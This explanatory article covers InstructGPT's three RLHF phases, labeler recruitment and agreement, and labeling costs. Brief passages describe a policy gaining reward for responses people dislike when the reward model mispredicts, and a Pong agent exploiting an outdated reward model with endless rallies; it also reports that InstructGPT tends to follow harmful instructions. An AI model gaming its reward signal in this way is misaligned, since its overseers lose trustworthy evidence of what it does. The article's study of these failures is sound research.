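# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in InstructGPT: the three training phases and what they cost

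## What InstructGPT was and how its three phases fit together

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made from an earlier model, GPT-3, and made the default on its commercial service in January 2022. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but often failed to do what users asked, so OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers, to write good answers to users' requests and rank answers that its models had produced. The company then trained GPT-3 further on both kinds of data. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, one model learns to predict their choices, and another model is trained to produce outputs that the first one scores highly.

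Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the three-phase procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They found that labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The procedure became the standard starting point for later work, and Lambert (2026) calls it the canonical recipe in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

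### Continuing text and following instructions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product becomes tiny as the response gets longer, so researchers use its logarithm, the log probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the sequence is 0.01 and its log probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or about −4.6.

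GPT-3 acquired its probabilities in pretraining, a long training run on a huge body of internet text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the log probability of the tokens that actually came next in the text. Nothing in this objective favors helping a user. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, likewise says that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word rather than to perform the user's task safely.

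Two examples from Ouyang and colleagues show the result. They asked the largest GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories. That is a reasonable way to continue a web page, where one writing exercise often follows another. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, the same model wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. InstructGPT wrote the story and explained the list, though its explanation was not quite right. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the contrast, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Users could also get GPT-3 to follow a request by prompting it carefully, for instance by putting a few worked examples first.

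Newer and larger pretrained models still do this. Lambert prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kind described here, answered in two sentences.

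Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model. It changes the same weights, using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The computer processes these examples in batches of a few dozen or a few hundred. After each batch, it works out whether each weight should go up or down and adjusts them all slightly. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, so 3,200 examples in batches of 32 give 100 updates per epoch. Too high a learning rate can undo what the model learned in pretraining, and too many epochs can make it fit the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

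### Policy, reward and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to collect more reward in future. The part that chooses the actions is called the policy. In InstructGPT, the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. An episode consists of one prompt, one response sampled from the policy, and the reward for that response.

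As Lambert points out, this is an unusual form of reinforcement learning. In a video game, each move changes the situation the player faces next, but here the response has no effect on which prompt comes next. A language model also starts with a great deal of ability, whereas a game-playing policy usually starts from random behavior. Optimizing carelessly for reward can destroy that ability, so the training needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began.

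That measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose a question allows only the answers "yes" and "no". The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

KL(policy‖start) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37,

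in units called nats, because the logarithm is the natural one. If the two distributions were identical the result would be zero. The order matters: swapping policy and start gives 0.51.

A real prompt has too many possible responses to compute this sum in full, so the training estimates it from samples. For each response the policy produces, the computer subtracts the starting model's log probability for that response from the policy's. In the example, a "yes" yields +0.59 and a "no" yields −1.61, and the average over many samples from the policy is 0.37. OpenAI multiplied the difference for each response by a small coefficient, beta, and subtracted the result, called the KL penalty, from the reward. If the policy has made a response much more probable than it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward, so the response has to be better to receive the same total.

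### The three phases

In phase one, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labelers write example responses to prompts, called demonstrations, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them by predicting their tokens. In phase two, labelers rank several model-written responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A reward model trained on these rankings takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which is higher for responses that labelers would probably like more. In phase three, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected, while limiting how much any one update changes the policy. The expectation comes from another model, the value function, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.

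| Phase | What goes in | Models whose weights change | What comes out | Frozen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with demonstrations | GPT-3 | A supervised model that responds to instructions | None |
| Two: reward modeling | Prompts with ranked responses | The reward model | A model that scores any response to a prompt | None; the models that wrote the responses have finished their part |
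| Three: reinforcement learning | Prompts without human labels, and pretraining text in the final version | The policy and the value function | InstructGPT | The reward model and the reference model |

The reference model in the last row is a frozen copy of the supervised model that the policy starts from. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy.

The work is divided this way because people can judge only a limited number of responses. Phase three ran for 256,000 episodes, too many for a team of 40 to judge every response as it appeared. The reward model, trained on judgments people gave once in phase two, scores the responses instead and can be used as often as needed. But from phase three onward the policy is trained on predictions of human judgment, and where those predictions are wrong, it can gain reward for responses that people don't like.

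Ouyang and colleagues trained policies in three sizes, with 1.3 billion (1.3B), 6B and 175B weights. They used one 6B reward model to score the outputs of all three, including the largest policy, which was about 30 times the reward model's size. A 175B reward model was less stable to train and would have required far more compute in phase three. Sharing one reward model also made the three policies easier to compare.

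The reward model of phase two and the policies of phase three started from different models, although diagrams of the method suggest that both started from the supervised model of phase one. The policies started from supervised models trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. These were separate from the supervised model that the researchers used as their baseline, which trained for 16 epochs. The reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets rather than on the demonstrations. The researchers chose it "mostly for historical reasons" and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from a supervised model. Lambert's summary, in which the reward model starts from the instruction-tuned one, fits the general description in the main text of the OpenAI paper but not the final model in its appendix. OpenAI stated that the versions it deployed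 to customers used the same human data as the research models but a "slightly different training method".

### From video games to instructions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to Atari games and simulated robots before the method was used on large language models. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained on the reward model's predictions. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. One simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which it was unclear how to write a reward function,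 from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

These experiments also raised the question of when people should give their judgments, which still mattered when the method was applied to language. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy together, collecting new comparisons throughout. When they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the policy sometimes reached situations that the reward model had never learned to score. In the game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical rallies. That test used simulated human judgments, but the problem does not depend on who does the judging.

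*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. It already used the main parts of InstructGPT's third phase: a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty against the original model. On tasks of style, such as continuing a passage from a book in a cheerful tone, 5,000 human choices were enough for people to prefer the new model's text 86% of the time. Summaries needed 60,000 and were worse than the labelers' ratings implied. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The timing of the judgments made no real difference for style, but it again mattered for summaries of Reddit posts, where labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time.

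In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) focused on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1.3B and 6.7B parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries, then used the result both as the policy's starting point and as the reference for the KL penalty. They also switched from collecting comparisons continuously to sending labelers large batches, retrained on everything gathered so far, and put much more effort into training the labelers and checking their work. People preferred the 1.3B model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times as large.

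Most of the method existed by 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues mainly extended it to a wider range of tasks. Summarization, the only task in the 2020 work, made up 4.2% of the customer prompts in their reward-model data. Open-ended writing accounted for 45.6%, general questions for 12.4% and brainstorming for 11.2%, with chat, rewriting, classification and other requests making up the rest. No single standard of quality covers all of these tasks, so labelers had to infer what each user wanted and judge the responses against that.

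The other addition was to mix ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining text into the PPO updates. Phase three on its own lowered the models' scores on several public language tests, and the mixing reduced this drop. The researchers called this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they mean by InstructGPT in their paper.

InstructGPT's timing of human judgments fell somewhere between that of its predecessors. Phases two and three can repeat: labelers rank responses from the latest policy, a new reward model trains on the enlarged set, and a new policy trains against it. OpenAI did some of this repetition, but most of its comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. The reward model had therefore trained on relatively few responses like those it would score late in phase three. This seems less risky than the Pong result suggests, because the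 Pong policy began with random play and changed completely, while InstructGPT's policy began as a supervised model and the KL penalty kept it near its starting point. The reward model therefore had less unfamiliar text to score. Later developers have tended to repeat the phases. Meta's Llama 2 went through five documented rounds of RLHF, and by 2026, according to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude involved many rounds of training.

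## Collecting prompts, demonstrations and rankings

All three phases need prompts, but at the start OpenAI had few that gave plain instructions. Customers who used GPT-3 through its API, a service that lets outside software send text to a model, usually wrote text for it to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped at the third entry. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked labelers to write the first prompts.

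The labelers wrote three kinds of prompts. For plain prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as a request to classify the sentiment of tweets, followed by tweets marked positive or negative. User-based prompts matched the uses people had described when applying for access to the API. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first rewrote their applications as general tasks.

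OpenAI used this material to train an early InstructGPT by supervised learning alone and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts into a model, and they supplied most of the prompts used in the rest of the project. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products because it was easier to get informed consent in the Playground. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI displayed a notice that it might train on their prompts.

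The researchers removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening, and kept at most 200 prompts per user (per organization, according to the paper's appendix). They put all of each customer's prompts into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so they never tested a model on prompts from a customer whose data it had trained on. They also dropped training prompts that contained personal information. Few customers can have reached the 200-prompt limit, since they averaged about five prompts each in the reward-model training set and six in the reinforcement learning set. Those averages imply around 5,000 customers in each set.

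| Training set | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses for each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning but only 20% of those for the reward model. GPT-3 therefore learned to imitate people mainly on tasks the labelers had made up, and OpenAI got most of its information about good answers to real requests from the rankings.

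### How much the labelers wrote

Labelers wrote fewer than 11,295 separate instructions for the prompts in the first row, because the researchers built several training examples from a single few-shot instruction. For example, if a labeler wrote one instruction and five tweets with their sentiments, the researchers could make five training examples, each with a different tweet as the question, its sentiment as the demonstration, and the other four pairs in the prompt. OpenAI did not publish the number of separate instructions.

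The lengths of the prompts and demonstrations fit this account. Prompts written by labelers averaged 437 tokens, and the demonstrations for them averaged 38, with half at 18 tokens or fewer. Few-shot classification tasks have this pattern of a long prompt and a very short answer. Customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens, and the demonstrations for them averaged 88. The demonstrations in the training and validation sets total about 620,000 tokens, counting any repeats.

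### Choosing and guiding the labelers

OpenAI found its roughly 40 labelers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. None of them was a programmer, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), Scale AI's account of a talk by Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper.

Some of the customers' prompts were likely to involve sexual, violent or political material, so OpenAI screened candidates partly for how they handled it. Candidates marked which texts in a test set were sensitive and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on each comparison and an average rating of 6, though the final choice was subjective. Candidates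 were also asked to list the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that covered many groups between them.

The researchers trained the new labelers, gave them written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They revised the instructions throughout the project as they found confusing passages or changed their minds about what to measure. They kept the team small because it was easier to stay in close contact with a few people working full time.

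For each prompt, a labeler first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the responses from best to worst and could mark similar ones as tied. The reward model was trained only on these rankings.

### Agreement between labelers

Labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices between two responses. OpenAI also hired a held-out group from the same two suppliers. These labelers took no screening test, produced no training data, and agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have made labelers more consistent with each other, though the two groups may have judged different material.

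A comparison may have no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on managing annotators, points out that people's preferences differ and no true label exists to check them against, which rules out many of the usual methods of quality control. If every comparison did have a right answer, and each labeler independently found it with probability p, two labelers would agree, by both being right or both being wrong, with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to the agreement rate of 0.726 gives a p of about 0.84, so each labeler would be wrong about one time in six.

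Agreement near 73% was normal for this kind of work. Labelers reached the same figure in *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser. The AI company Anthropic found only 63% agreement among its annotators, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) estimates that noise often exceeds 20% in real preference datasets. In the earlier summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues did no better than paid labelers, agreeing with each other 73% of the time. When they discussed the comparisons first, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement probably came from oversights, such as missing an error in a summary, but people who discuss a question may also just adopt one person's view.

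To save money, OpenAI usually paid for only one label per comparison, although having several people label each one would have reduced the noise. Stiennon and colleagues had found that taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but at three times the price, which could instead pay for labels on three times as many examples. They also found that discarding low-confidence labels, or the work of less reliable labelers, did not improve the reward model. Both results favor having more labeled examples over having more reliable labels. But a single label doesn't show whether a choice was careless or whether people really differ on the comparison, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labels would have helped them find such disagreements.

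### Why labelers ranked up to nine responses

Stiennon and colleagues had shown labelers two summaries at a time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI showed labelers four to nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields a comparison for every pair. Ranking produces many more comparisons than judging separate pairs for the same amount of reading.

| Responses ranked together | Comparisons obtained | Responses read when ranking | Responses read if each pair were a separate task |
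|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 30 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 72 |

Ranking nine responses together also means the labeler reads the prompt once, instead of once for each of the 36 possible pairs. Prompts in the reward-model set averaged 199 tokens.

But the 36 comparisons contain less information than 36 separate judgments would. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 orders, and 19 well-chosen comparisons are enough to find the right one. The other 17 follow from those, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Comparisons from one ranking overlap so much that the researchers had to keep them together when they trained the reward model.

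With four to nine responses per prompt, the 33,207 rankings contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, counting ties. OpenAI gave no exact total, but described it as about ten times the number of prompts.

### Helpfulness first in training, harmlessness first in evaluation

When a customer asked for something harmful, labelers had to weigh doing what the customer wanted against avoiding harm. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to reverse that priority in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

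OpenAI did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and it had not worked out which ones. Which requests the model should refuse depends on where a customer uses it. Violent text might be unacceptable in a customer-service assistant but useful to someone building a filter for it. A model that learned to refuse might also start refusing innocent requests. OpenAI wanted customers to be able to adjust refusals for their own products, and left that for later work.

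Early in the project, OpenAI asked labelers whether each response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labelers had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. OpenAI then asked narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violence or insulted a protected group.

The evaluation instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, but labelers could still prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the request concerned a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or lending. Labelers marked only 6.9% of the reward-model training prompts as sensitive, so the conflict between helpfulness and harm affected a limited share of the data. Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness can arise more widely, because almost any request for information can produce an answer that looks helpful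 but is false.

The reward model learned from people who had been told to put the user's request first, so reinforcement learning gave the policy little reward for refusing. As a result, the models usually follow an instruction even when that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

### Whose preferences the models learned

The labelers were not a cross-section of the people who would use InstructGPT. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. Each person counts for about five percentage points, so the survey gives only a rough picture of the team.

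The researchers and OpenAI's customers also influenced the result. The researchers wrote the instructions, settled difficult cases in the chat room and chose labelers partly for agreeing with their own rankings. They suspect, for example, that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The prompts came from customers, whom OpenAI admitted from a waiting list for most of the project. The first people on that list were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks. The people who would use the customers' products had no direct say. Labelers couldn't see where a response would appear and had only the prompt to guide them.

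Ouyang and colleagues claim that the method can fit a model to a particular group for a particular purpose, not that any of these groups is the right one to decide how a model should behave. To test whether the reward model had learned individual labelers' habits, they split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. These models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, and the held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

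Both tests used people from the same suppliers who were doing the same paid job. The tests are good evidence that the models did not depend on the quirks of a few individuals, but they provide little evidence about how older people, people who don't speak English or members of a particular minority would judge the responses. More labelers from the same suppliers would not have solved this, and neither would averaging their views. The researchers suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight. They also suggest models that customers could adapt to different groups' values, though that leaves open who chooses the groups and how people can opt out.

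Anthropic's labeling team at the time was about as small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a main group of around 30 workers, about half from Upwork and half from the US workforce of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks and supplied 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Even within a small team, the way a company organizes the work can determine whose preferences count most.

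### What the labels cost

OpenAI never published what it paid for this data. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the data and computation together cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3. For the earlier summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues reported "thousands of labeler hours" for a training set of 64,832 comparisons, plus a great deal of researchers' time. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 10,000, each comparison took roughly two to nine minutes of labeler time.

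Evidence on pay is also indirect. Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour* summarizes an NBC News report on people who label data for OpenAI, and Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* adds that they received no benefits. Neither article is specifically about the InstructGPT labelers, who lived in several countries and may have earned different rates. Of the 19 labelers in OpenAI's survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair. The much lower figure in Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) is for a different job, labeling toxic text to make ChatGPT safer.

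These figures allow a rough estimate for the 33,207 rankings in the reward model's training set. The least certain input is how long one ranking took. In the WebGPT project, comparing two long answers and their references took about ten minutes. InstructGPT's labelers judged more responses per prompt but had no references to check. A published screenshot of their interface shows a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds on the third of 11 pages. At that pace, all 11 would take about 21 minutes, but the screenshot contains placeholder text, so this is weak evidence. The estimate below assumes 5, 10 or 20 minutes per ranking.

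| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per ranking | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Hours of work | 2,767 | 5,535 | 11,069 |
| Cost per hour, including any fees | $15 | $20 | $30 |
| Total | $42,000 | $111,000 | $332,000 |

The low estimate uses the reported wage of $15 an hour, without fees. The middle estimate adds a third for the company that supplies the workers, and the high estimate doubles the wage to allow for better pay or a larger fee. A fee of one-third is realistic for at least one platform. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labeling, reports £234 in wages and £78 in fees on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. If many InstructGPT labelers earned less than $15 an hour, even the low estimate is too high.

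The middle estimate is about three and a half weeks of full-time work for 40 people, so the training rankings were probably only part of what the team did. The labelers also ranked responses to 17,887 validation prompts, which would increase each total by just over half. They wrote the demonstrations and did the final evaluations too. The estimate also omits the labelers' own training and all of the researchers' time.

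In the middle case, a ranking costs $3.33, or $0.09 to $0.56 per comparison, depending on how many responses the labeler ranked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a mixture of human and AI-generated labels, paid a similar $0.10 to $0.70 per human comparison. Each comparison took ten seconds to five minutes, and fewer than 20 annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 a week. Simpler work can cost less. The hate-speech study paid about $0.08 per label, including fees, with workers earning £9 an hour.

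Even cheap labels can cost far more than the computation that uses them. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75. *Balancing the Budget* also cites a 2021 estimate that human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00 per example, or $5,000 to $10,000 for the set. That experiment used a small model and a cheap form of fine-tuning, and the ratio of labeling cost to computing cost is different for reinforcement learning on a 175B model. In his talk, Ouyang argued that money might be better spent on human feedback than on computation, since the smallest InstructGPT beat a far larger GPT-3. Andresen reported his argument for Scale AI, which sells labeled data, but the comparison between the two models comes from OpenAI's own tests.

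Pay for general work has changed less than pay for expertise. A freelance journalist who found work on Scale AI's Outlier platform in 2024 told Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, that most of her projects there paid $17 to $20 an hour. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stagecraft project employs 3,000 to 4,000 people at those rates to create realistic tasks from occupations such as soil science and commercial flying. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes still higher rates for a few experts in a market where the recruiting company Mercor supplies contractors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At Stagecraft's rates, the 5,535 hours in the middle estimate would cost between $277,000 and $2.8 million.

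## Phase one: supervised fine-tuning

Phase one trains GPT-3 to predict the labelers' demonstrations one token at a time. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text is now a set of good responses to requests. For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces a number called the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the demonstration after the prompt and the tokens before it. For the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 4.6. Raising the last probability to 0.5 reduces it to 3.0.

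The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual practice. In OpenAI's data, the prompts that labelers wrote were more than ten times as long as the demonstrations for them, so if the sum included prompt tokens, they would account for over 90% of its terms on those examples.

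### What the loss leaves out

Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that this loss does not distinguish between a serious error, such as a made-up fact, and a trivial one, such as a different synonym. Suppose a demonstration contains the word "large", and the model gives "large" and "big" a probability of 0.5 each. The loss for that word is 0.69. If another demonstration names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the model gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is again 0.69, although half of the model's answers would be wrong.

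The loss also rewards imitating careless demonstrations as much as good ones. During training, the model predicts each token from text a labeler wrote, but in use it continues from its own output, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the demonstrations.

The fine-tuning data contains no bad responses. They become less probable only because probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of the labeler's token lowers that of the other tokens as a group. The data doesn't show which of those other tokens would also have been acceptable. The rankings in phase two provide some of that information.

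Each demonstration teaches a model much more than a comparison does. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an OpenAI project that came just before InstructGPT, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that a comparison contains less than one bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands. But their labelers needed about four minutes to write a summary and only a minute and a half to compare two, not counting reading the passage. Extra demonstrations also brought diminishing returns. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. It therefore makes sense to start with demonstrations and move to comparisons once the model writes responses worth comparing.

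### Two sets of supervised models

Accounts of InstructGPT often treat the supervised baseline and the policies' starting models as one, but OpenAI trained them separately and with different settings.

| | Baseline | Starting point and KL reference |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 16 | 2 |
| Pretraining text mixed in | None | 10% |
| Peak learning rate, 1.3B | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Peak learning rate, 6B | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
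| Peak learning rate, 175B | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rates tried (1.3B, 6B, 175B) | 7, 7, 5 | 5, 5, 3 |
| Batch size | 32; 8 for 175B | 32; 8 for 175B |
| Basis for selection | Reward-model score | Low loss on held-out demonstrations and pretraining text |

In both sets, the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak, falling fastest in the middle. The researchers tested learning rates that were each a fixed multiple of the one before, and chose the numbers of epochs to test for the baseline in the same way. They also trained the baseline with residual dropout of 0.2. This zeroes a random fifth of the values each layer contributes at each update, which makes it harder for the model to memorize particular examples.

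With 12,725 demonstrations, training for 16 epochs took about 6,400 updates for the two smaller baselines and 25,000 for the largest, which used smaller batches. The starting models saw only enough demonstrations for about 800 updates at the two smaller sizes and 3,200 at the largest. Phase one took little computation in both cases. OpenAI reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for a 175B supervised model, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

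OpenAI's earlier projects handled this phase more simply. Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models for one epoch and used the same models as the baseline, the starting point for reinforcement learning, and the KL reference. Wu and colleagues also trained for one epoch. They considered starting each new round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy, but those policies' outputs had become less varied. One policy, for example, came to favor summaries that began with "[X] reflects". So they started each round from the latest supervised model instead.

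Labelers' preference for InstructGPT over the supervised baseline did not come from reinforcement learning alone, because InstructGPT did not start from that baseline. It started from a separate model fine-tuned for 2 epochs instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. Anyone who reproduces the method with the 16-epoch settings will start reinforcement learning from a model that fits the demonstrations much more closely than OpenAI's did.

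### Why more training helped despite overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on a validation set of demonstrations began to rise after one epoch, which is a sign of overfitting and normally a reason to stop training. But with further epochs, the models' responses kept getting higher scores from the reward model and higher ratings from people.

The researchers did not explain this, but a likely reason is that a demonstration is only one of many good responses. Suppose further training lowers the model's probability for "large" from 0.5 to 0.02 and raises its probability for "big" to 0.98. If the labeler wrote "large", the loss for that word rises from 0.69 to 3.9, even though "big" would be just as good. A more confident model can therefore do badly at predicting a labeler's exact words while writing better responses.

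Later experiments support this account. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), researchers pretrained a model with one billion weights on the same text for 64 epochs. Its validation loss rose, but on multiple-choice questions the gap between the log probabilities of right and wrong answers kept widening. The loss depends on how probable the right answer is, but the model only has to find that answer more probable than the wrong ones to choose it.

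Fine-tuning may do more than make a model more confident. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) describes a model trained until its loss on the training data was almost zero. Its perplexity on new text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from around 1 to over 10, while the text it wrote became much less repetitive. In about 38% of steps, its most probable token differed from the original model's, so training had changed which tokens ranked first as well as increasing the model's confidence. However, the experiment always selected the most probable token, and a varied vocabulary is only a small part of what labelers mean by quality.

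### Choosing models by reward-model score

Ouyang and colleagues chose their baseline models by reward-model score. Each candidate generated responses to the validation prompts, and the reward model scored them. They found that these scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss, which would have led them to stop training after one epoch.

The method is circular because phase one needs the reward model from phase two to finish, and the reward model depends on supervised models, which wrote most of the responses that labelers ranked. An earlier supervised model, chosen in another way, therefore has to write the first responses, and the three phases run in sequence only on the first pass.

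The same reward model picked the baseline and set the goal for InstructGPT, which creates a second difficulty. If it overrated long responses, for example, it would tend to pick a baseline that wrote too much, and the mistake would not show in the scores. Human ratings provide a check on this, and they rose along with the scores. Using the reward model to pick the baseline also probably made the baseline harder for InstructGPT to beat, since it gave the baseline some of the reward model's benefit.

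The starting models for reinforcement learning avoided this circularity because the researchers chose their learning rates for low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. The researchers had found validation loss to be the poorer guide for the baseline, but a baseline has to write good responses immediately, while a starting model has to leave room for improvement and keep the abilities it gained in pretraining.

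### How many demonstrations, and how many epochs

Later work suggests that OpenAI had enough demonstrations to teach a model to follow instructions. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments...* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues fine-tuned 1,070 models with roughly 7 billion weights each. They compared training sets of 1,000 and 20,000 examples on three of the pretrained models and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the larger sets. The best predictor of improvement was the probability the pretrained model already assigned to the training text. LIMA, a carefully curated dataset, gave no substantial advantage over two ordinary ones.

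Developers still use far more data now. *Instella* (2025) reports three epochs of training on 2.3 million pairs of instructions and responses for an open 3B model. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports using more than 290 billion tokens for supervised training, before reinforcement learning, of a model that carries out tasks by typing commands. InstructGPT's demonstrations totaled about 620,000 tokens. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the result for 1,000 examples, because a pretrained model may need few examples to learn that it should answer a request but many more to learn to use tools or solve long problems.

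Repeating a small set of examples can also work better than adding new ones. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of examples. They trained on long written-out solutions by other models and tested on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Olmo3-7B, an open model, averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one epoch on 51,200. They had tuned the learning rate for the single-epoch case, so the comparison did not favor repetition. As at OpenAI, validation loss rose while performance improved.

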